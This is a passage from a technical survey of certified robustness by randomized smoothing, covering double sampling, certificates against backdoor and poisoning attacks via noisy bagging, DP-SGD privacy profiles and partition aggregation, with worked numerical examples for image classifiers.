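Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, keep the smoothed classifier as it is and query the base classifier under a second noise distribution as well. Call that distribution ρ, and let q be the top class's probability under it. The added constraint is E_ρ[f] = q. The worst classifier assigns the top class wherever ν′ is below λν + μρ, and for a fixed attack the dual bound is

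λp + μq − ∫ (λν + μρ − ν′)₊.

In the three-outcome example, with ν = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), ν′ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and p = 0.9, the exact bound from p alone is 0.75. A well-chosen second measurement, q = 0.88 under ρ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), raises the bound to 0.87. Setting λ = −0.5 and μ = 1.5 makes λν + μρ equal to ν′ at every outcome, so the integral is zero and the bound is λp + μq = −0.45 + 1.32 = 0.87. This is the true attacked probability for every classifier that fits both measurements.

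This works so well because ρ is a mixture of the clean noise and this particular attacked noise. A real attacker can move a picture in thousands of directions, but one extra distribution cannot lie close to all of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues use noise from a generalised Gaussian family that Zhang and colleagues proposed, and their second distribution is a truncated version of the same family.

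If ρ is ν truncated to a ball around x, then p and q together determine how much of the top class's probability lies inside the ball and how much outside. The worst classifier must match both amounts, so it assigns points to the top class separately in each region, again in order of likelihood ratio.

For a fixed noise level, the ordinary ℓ2 radius does not grow with the number of input entries d. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that double sampling can certify a radius proportional to √d "under mild assumptions". They present this as evidence that the method may break smoothing's curse of dimensionality, the shrinking of the certified ℓ∞ radius as d grows.

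An idealised case shows where such growth can come from. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the base classifier returns the top class everywhere inside a ball that holds 90% of the noise and nowhere outside it. From p = 0.9 alone, the radius is 1.282. If we also know that q = 1, the prediction stays the same as long as half the attacked noise is in the ball. An attack of length r raises the squared length of the noise by about r², and half the noise stays in the ball until this increase reaches about 1.28√(2d). The radius therefore grows like the fourth root of d, and is 10.1 for an image with 3,072 entries. If the squared length of the noise varies by an amount proportional to d, the same argument shows that the radius grows like √d.

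This result depends mostly on the condition q = 1, which no finite sample can establish. Suppose instead that the base classifier errs only beyond a hyperplane 4σ from x. An attack slightly longer than 4σ can put more than half the noise beyond the hyperplane and change the prediction. With 100,000 samples from the Gaussian and 100,000 from its truncated version, the chance of seeing no errors is about 0.2%. Because this exceeds 0.1%, a certificate with a 0.1% error rate cannot exceed 4σ, even if every sample agrees. Drawing all 200,000 samples from the original Gaussian would give almost the same limit, 3.98σ. Below this limit, the second measurement can still enlarge the radius when p is well below 1.

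*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is a follow-up reproducibility study with its own ablations. Another follow-up, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024), studies the choice of noise for both ordinary and double sampling randomized smoothing.

### What the extra measurements cost

Every measured constraint has sampling error, and a wrong constraint can exclude the real base classifier and so produce a false certificate. The failure probabilities of all the estimates must therefore add up to no more than α. Splitting the usual α of 0.001 between two estimates barely matters, but also splitting the samples, with 50,000 noisy copies for each of two distributions, lowers the highest radius that the original measurement alone could certify from 3.81σ to 3.61σ. For an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same class,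 this loss can exceed the gain from the second measurement.

The extra constraints can also require confidence bounds in both directions. In the three-outcome example, λ is negative, so the guaranteed probability falls as p rises, and the certificate needs an upper bound on p as well as a lower bound.

Adding a second multiplier also expands the dual search from a line to a plane, with a new discrepancy integral to compute at each point. A poor search still gives a valid but looser bound. However, one must also prove which attack is worst, and the worst attack may depend on the multipliers. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed a dual method that is customised for their noise family and accounts for sampling error.

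Extra measurements take the most work when noise is added during training, because measuring the class probability under a second distribution would mean training a second collection of networks. Rose and Oprea would need another 1,000 networks for their CIFAR-10 experiments. Their certificates use only the top two class probabilities, and they leave open whether information about the base learner or the dataset could strengthen the certificates.

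## How are certificates computed when the noise has several steps?

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some training examples so that the trained network reacts to a hidden pattern, called a trigger, and later adds the trigger to a test input. Rose and Oprea certify against both changes by smoothing the training set and the test input together, so the base classifier includes the training process.

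### The training set as part of the input

The attacker may replace up to m of the n training examples, but may not add or delete any. Separate limits apply to how far each altered example's features can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move.

The procedure first draws k training examples at random, usually with replacement (bagging), then adds noise to their features and labels and to the test input. Earlier defences use parts of this procedure. The bagging certificate of Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) uses only the random draw, while RAB, by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set.

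Bagging makes ν a mixture of nᵏ distributions. When the draws are made with replacement, they are independent, so this sum factors and one can calculate the likelihood ratio at a given noisy training set. Without replacement, the sum does not factor. Even when it does, the Neyman–Pearson rule is hard to apply because it requires the total probability of every region of constant likelihood ratio. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the ratio at a noisy image depends on its distance from all 60,000 training images. One must also find the worst attack. If the attacker may alter 600 images, one would have to search over every choice of 600 and every direction in which each could move.

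### Grouping the draws by altered examples

Rose and Oprea avoid these regions by pairing each possible draw from the clean training set with the same draw from the altered one. The two draws have the same probability, so the averaging bound for mixtures applies. Most of the pairs are also interchangeable. For the kinds of noise they use, the bound on a pair depends only on s, the number of altered examples in the draw. When the attacker has altered m of n examples, s follows a binomial distribution, and the bound becomes

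D_f(ν′‖ν) ≤ Σ Binom(s; k, m/n) · D_s, summed over s = 0, 1, …, k.

Here D_s is the largest divergence the attacker can cause when the draw contains s altered examples. The sum has k + 1 terms instead of nᵏ.

Suppose the procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features, and the attacker moves each altered example by at most ε in ℓ2 norm. Together, s altered examples move by at most ε√s, so D_s is the divergence between two Gaussians whose means are ε√s/σ standard deviations apart. The table shows the calculation of the total variation bound for k = 100, 1% altered examples and ε = σ.

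| Altered examples in the draw | Probability | Total variation distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.521 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.614 | 0.037 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | about 0.69 | 0.013 |

The products add up to 0.288. With bagging alone, one altered example can make a draw completely distinguishable, so each distance below the first row becomes 1 and the total rises to 0.634.

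With two classes, the Gaussian version can certify any prediction with p above 0.788. Bagging alone can't certify any, because the distance is larger than 1/2. With 100 draws, its guarantee ends once the attacker alters 0.69% of the examples. KL divergence would also be a poor choice here, because its bound of 0.5 requires p above 0.898. Total variation does better because 37% of the draws contain no altered example and have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. At p = 0.788, the filling rule stops among these draws, so order 1 is the best hockey-stick order.

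Larger shifts reduce the benefit of the noise. In the next table, k is still 100 and 1% of the examples are still altered. The last column uses the best hockey-stick order for each shift.

| Shift of each altered example, ε/σ | Total variation bound | p needed with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.788 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.962 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.9999 |
| Unlimited | 0.634 | none suffices |

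### Adding a trigger and changing labels

If the attacker can also move the test input by ε_te, the combined shift becomes √(ε²s + ε_te²), and a draw without altered examples also contributes to the bound. In the first example above, a trigger of length σ raises the total variation bound from 0.288 to 0.501, which is just too large for any certificate of order 1. An order of about 2.5 still certifies predictions with p above 0.915.

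Label noise multiplies the likelihood ratio by a second, independent factor. Rose and Oprea account for this by averaging the Gaussian hockey-stick divergence over the possible label outcomes, dividing the order by the label's likelihood ratio for each outcome. Suppose there are two classes, the noise keeps each true label with probability 0.9, and the attacker flips the label of one example. Under the attacked distribution, that label's likelihood ratio is 9 with probability 0.9 and 1/9 with probability 0.1. If the example's features also move by σ, its total variation distance is 0.9 × 0.890 + 0.1 × 0.013 ≈ 0.803. The label flip alone gives a distance of 0.8, so changing one label in ten at random does little to mask the flip.

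The grouped sums give a hockey-stick bound at every order. The certification program puts these bounds and the measured p and p_B into the three-number problem of Dvijotham and colleagues, and uses binary search to find the largest m for which the top class must stay ahead. Changing the attack limit changes only the divergence bounds, so the same trained networks can be used for many threat models.

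### How much the added noise helped

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 small convolutional networks for MNIST and 1,000 larger ones for CIFAR-10. They did the same for two-class versions of MNIST, with only the digits 1 and 7, and CIFAR-10, with only aeroplanes and birds. Their 99.9% confidence level covers the whole test set at once, so with 10,000 test images and ten classes, each bound may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁸. When all the networks vote for the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.998 with 10,000 networks and 0.982 with 1,000.

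The MNIST experiments used k = 100 and σ = 0.5. When the attacker could shift each altered image by at most 1, the certified share of altered images was substantially larger than with an unlimited shift. At a limit of 2, most of this advantage was gone. These limits correspond to the shifts of 2σ and 4σ in the second table, where the p needed at 1% altered examples rises from 0.962 to 0.9999, which is higher than 10,000 votes can prove.

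The comparison with RAB shows how much subsampling contributes. On the two-digit dataset, with backdoor attacks of length 1 on both training and test images, RAB certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training examples were altered, while bagging with Gaussian noise kept a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%. RAB trains on all 13,007 images, so every altered image adds to the total shift. At σ = 1, a unanimous vote from 10,000 networks certifies a shift of at most 2.96, which is enough for seven altered images and the trigger, but 0.5% of the training set is 65 images. When 2% of the training set is altered, a bag of 100 images contains only two altered images on average.

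Without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with added noise, because training on noisy images makes a worse classifier. When the attacker could also change labels, noise improved on plain bagging only for the two-class datasets. On the two digits, strong feature and label noise gave certificates for up to 3.5% altered examples. Plain bagging with the same bags of 30 cannot certify more than 2.3%, even if the vote is unanimous. With ten classes, the harm from corrupted labels outweighed the benefit of a smaller divergence.

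Gaussian noise was usually the best choice for the features. Uniform noise was competitive only against ℓ1 attacks on fewer than 1.2% of the examples, and Laplace noise was slightly better only against ℓ1 attacks on 1.5% or more. Uniform noise may have done worse partly because Rose and Oprea had to use a loose relaxation to bound its worst case.

They also recovered BagFlip's certificates exactly for every threat model and noise that BagFlip covers. The new version is more flexible, because BagFlip treats a label as one more feature and so requires labels and features to have the same number of possible values and the same noise. If the attacker can change only a few of an image's d features, the new calculation is also much faster, because its running time no longer grows with d³.

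### Following noise through training

Other certificates put the noise into the training algorithm instead of the data. An early example is CRFL, a KL certificate for federated learning by Xie and colleagues. It assumes that all malicious clients attack in the same round and can scale up their updates to overwhelm the honest ones. The server trains a single model and uses the same noisy copies of its final weights for every test input, which takes far less computation than training a new network for each vote.

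*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies defences with several noisy steps at test time using trade-off functions, which describe how two distributions differ more exactly than KL divergence does. A trade-off function gives the lowest rate of missed detections at each rate of false alarms when testing which of the two distributions a sample came from. If T is the trade-off function between the clean and attacked noise, and the top class has probability p on the clean input, it keeps a probability of at least T(1 − p) under attack. For Gaussian steps, the squares of the shifts add. Two steps in which the attack shifts the noise by 0.6σ and 0.8σ therefore have the same trade-off function as one step with a shift of σ, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Combinations of different kinds of steps generally have no such formula.

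*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* replaces the missing formula with the numerical method described earlier, which adds log-likelihood ratios over independent steps. Each step needs a dominating pair, meaning two distributions whose hockey-stick divergence at every order is at least as large as any the attacker can cause. Convolving the distributions of the pairs' log-likelihood ratios gives the privacy profile δ(ε) of the whole procedure.

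The method also works when later steps depend on earlier results, as they do in training, provided the same pair dominates the next step whatever happened before. The prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the privacy-profile bound for the top class. The second is a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier does not return the runner-up after the attack.

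### Training with noisy gradient steps

The main application is DP-SGD, the noisy training procedure from the earlier example with added and removed records. An update to a modern network has millions of entries, but its dominating pair is one-dimensional. Suppose the attacker adds R examples, and each enters a step's batch with probability γ. The number that enter, j, follows a binomial distribution, and in the worst case all j push the update in the same direction. The clean distribution is a Gaussian centred at 0, and the attacked one is a mixture of Gaussians centred at the possible values of j, weighted by their binomial probabilities. Distances are in units of the limit on each example's contribution.

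For CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues used σ = 3, γ = 128/50,000 and eight passes through the data, which makes 3,125 steps. Since each step then behaves much like plain Gaussian noise, here with an average shift of γR, the whole training run is roughly equivalent to one Gaussian shifted by

γR√3125/σ = 0.048R standard deviations.

With two classes and p = 0.9, this certifies about 26 added or removed examples. If the attacker can also move the test input by one standard deviation of the test noise, the number falls to about 16. The shift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so longer training weakens the certificate unless it raises p enough to compensate.

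Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than Rényi-based accounting gives. They also found an error in an earlier Rényi analysis by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), which assumed that R changed examples could move an update no further than one can, when they can move it R times as far. The corrected bound treats any step that includes at least one changed example as if it included all R. This is valid but very pessimistic, since two changed examples rarely enter the same batch. In the CIFAR-10 setting with p = 0.9, the corrected accounting certifies only three changes, while the privacy profile certifies about 26.

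A second threat model lets the attacker move each of R training images a limited distance. The defence now also adds Gaussian noise to the training images before running DP-SGD. The proof pairs clean and attacked noisy images so that they coincide as often as possible, then multiplies the DP-SGD profile by the probability w that they differ. The printed theorem calculates w from a single length r, which is correct if r is the combined shift of all the altered images. If each of R images moves by r, the combined shift is r√R. For ten images that each move by half a standard deviation of the noise, w should be 0.57, but using r alone gives 0.20. The MNIST plots for this threat model show the number of altered images, each moved by a given distance, so they overstate the guarantee if the code used that distance as r in the printed formula.

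### Splitting the training data into buckets

Deep Partition Aggregation, introduced by Levine and Feizi (2021), divides the training set into N separate buckets by a fixed rule and trains one network on each. The networks then vote. One can describe this vote as random noise that picks one bucket, which allows Saxena and colleagues to combine it with any noise on the test input. If the attacker changes R buckets and the test noise has privacy profile δ_b(ε), the profile for both is

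δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

With probability R/N the procedure picks a changed bucket, and in the worst case the outcome then reveals the attack completely. Otherwise, only the test noise matters. For Gaussian test noise with standard deviation σ and an attack of length r, the top class keeps a probability of at least

(1 − ρ) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − ρ) ) − r/σ ), where ρ = R/N.

For p = 0.9, N = 100, R = 10 and r = σ, the bound is 0.9 × Φ(1.221 − 1) = 0.529, so the prediction is safe. A cruder method accounts for the test attack first, giving 0.611, then subtracts 0.1 for the changed buckets, giving 0.511. With the same p, N and r, the joint formula certifies up to 13 changed buckets, while the cruder method certifies up to 11.

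Rose and Oprea derive the same result from their grouping bound, with changed and unchanged buckets as the two groups. Their version shows that how substitutions are counted matters in practice. Saxena and colleagues count a substituted example as affecting one bucket. But if the rule assigns examples by hashing their contents, the original and its replacement can fall in different buckets, so one substitution can affect two. Ten substitutions could then change 20 buckets, and the bound in the example would fall to 0.448, too low to certify the prediction.

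### Noisy data or noisy training

The two approaches cover different attackers and are exact for different learners.

| | Bagging with noisy data | DP-SGD with test noise | Buckets with test noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the training set | Replaces examples, with limits on each | Adds or removes examples | Changes a limited number of buckets |
| Restriction on the learner | None | Must train with DP-SGD | None |
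| Bound exact for | Learners that know which examples they received | Learners that retain every noisy update | Any learner, if no two buckets have the same contents |
| Networks to train | One per vote | One per vote | One per bucket |

Saxena and colleagues prove that their DP-SGD certificate is black-box tight for additions and removals. The composed bound allows for a final network that preserves the noisy update from every step. A contrived network could store each update in separate weights, but an ordinary one overwrites much of that information, so it may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. CRFL can account for some of this loss because its KL bound shrinks in each clean round after the attack, whereas composing dominating pairs never lowers the bound.

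Rose and Oprea's framework is the more general of the two for attackers who make limited changes to existing examples. It handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, label changes and several kinds of noise without restricting the training algorithm. The privacy approach can use many existing analyses, but it mostly covers attackers who add or remove whole examples. Its experiments also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates assume that the attacker did not tamper with the pretraining data. Rose and Oprea trained every network from random weights.

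Small bags reduce the computation needed to train a network for every vote. For MNIST, 10,000 networks that each make 200 passes through 100 images process as many images as about 3,300 passes through the full training set. The CIFAR-10 experiments amount to 4,000 full passes. With DP-SGD, 1,000 networks at eight passes each would need 8,000, and Saxena and colleagues also averaged over 50 augmented copies of each image. Bucket training takes much less computation because each image belongs to one bucket, so training all 100 networks for 400 passes processes as many images as 400 passes through the full dataset. Those networks can then vote on any number of noisy test inputs without further training.
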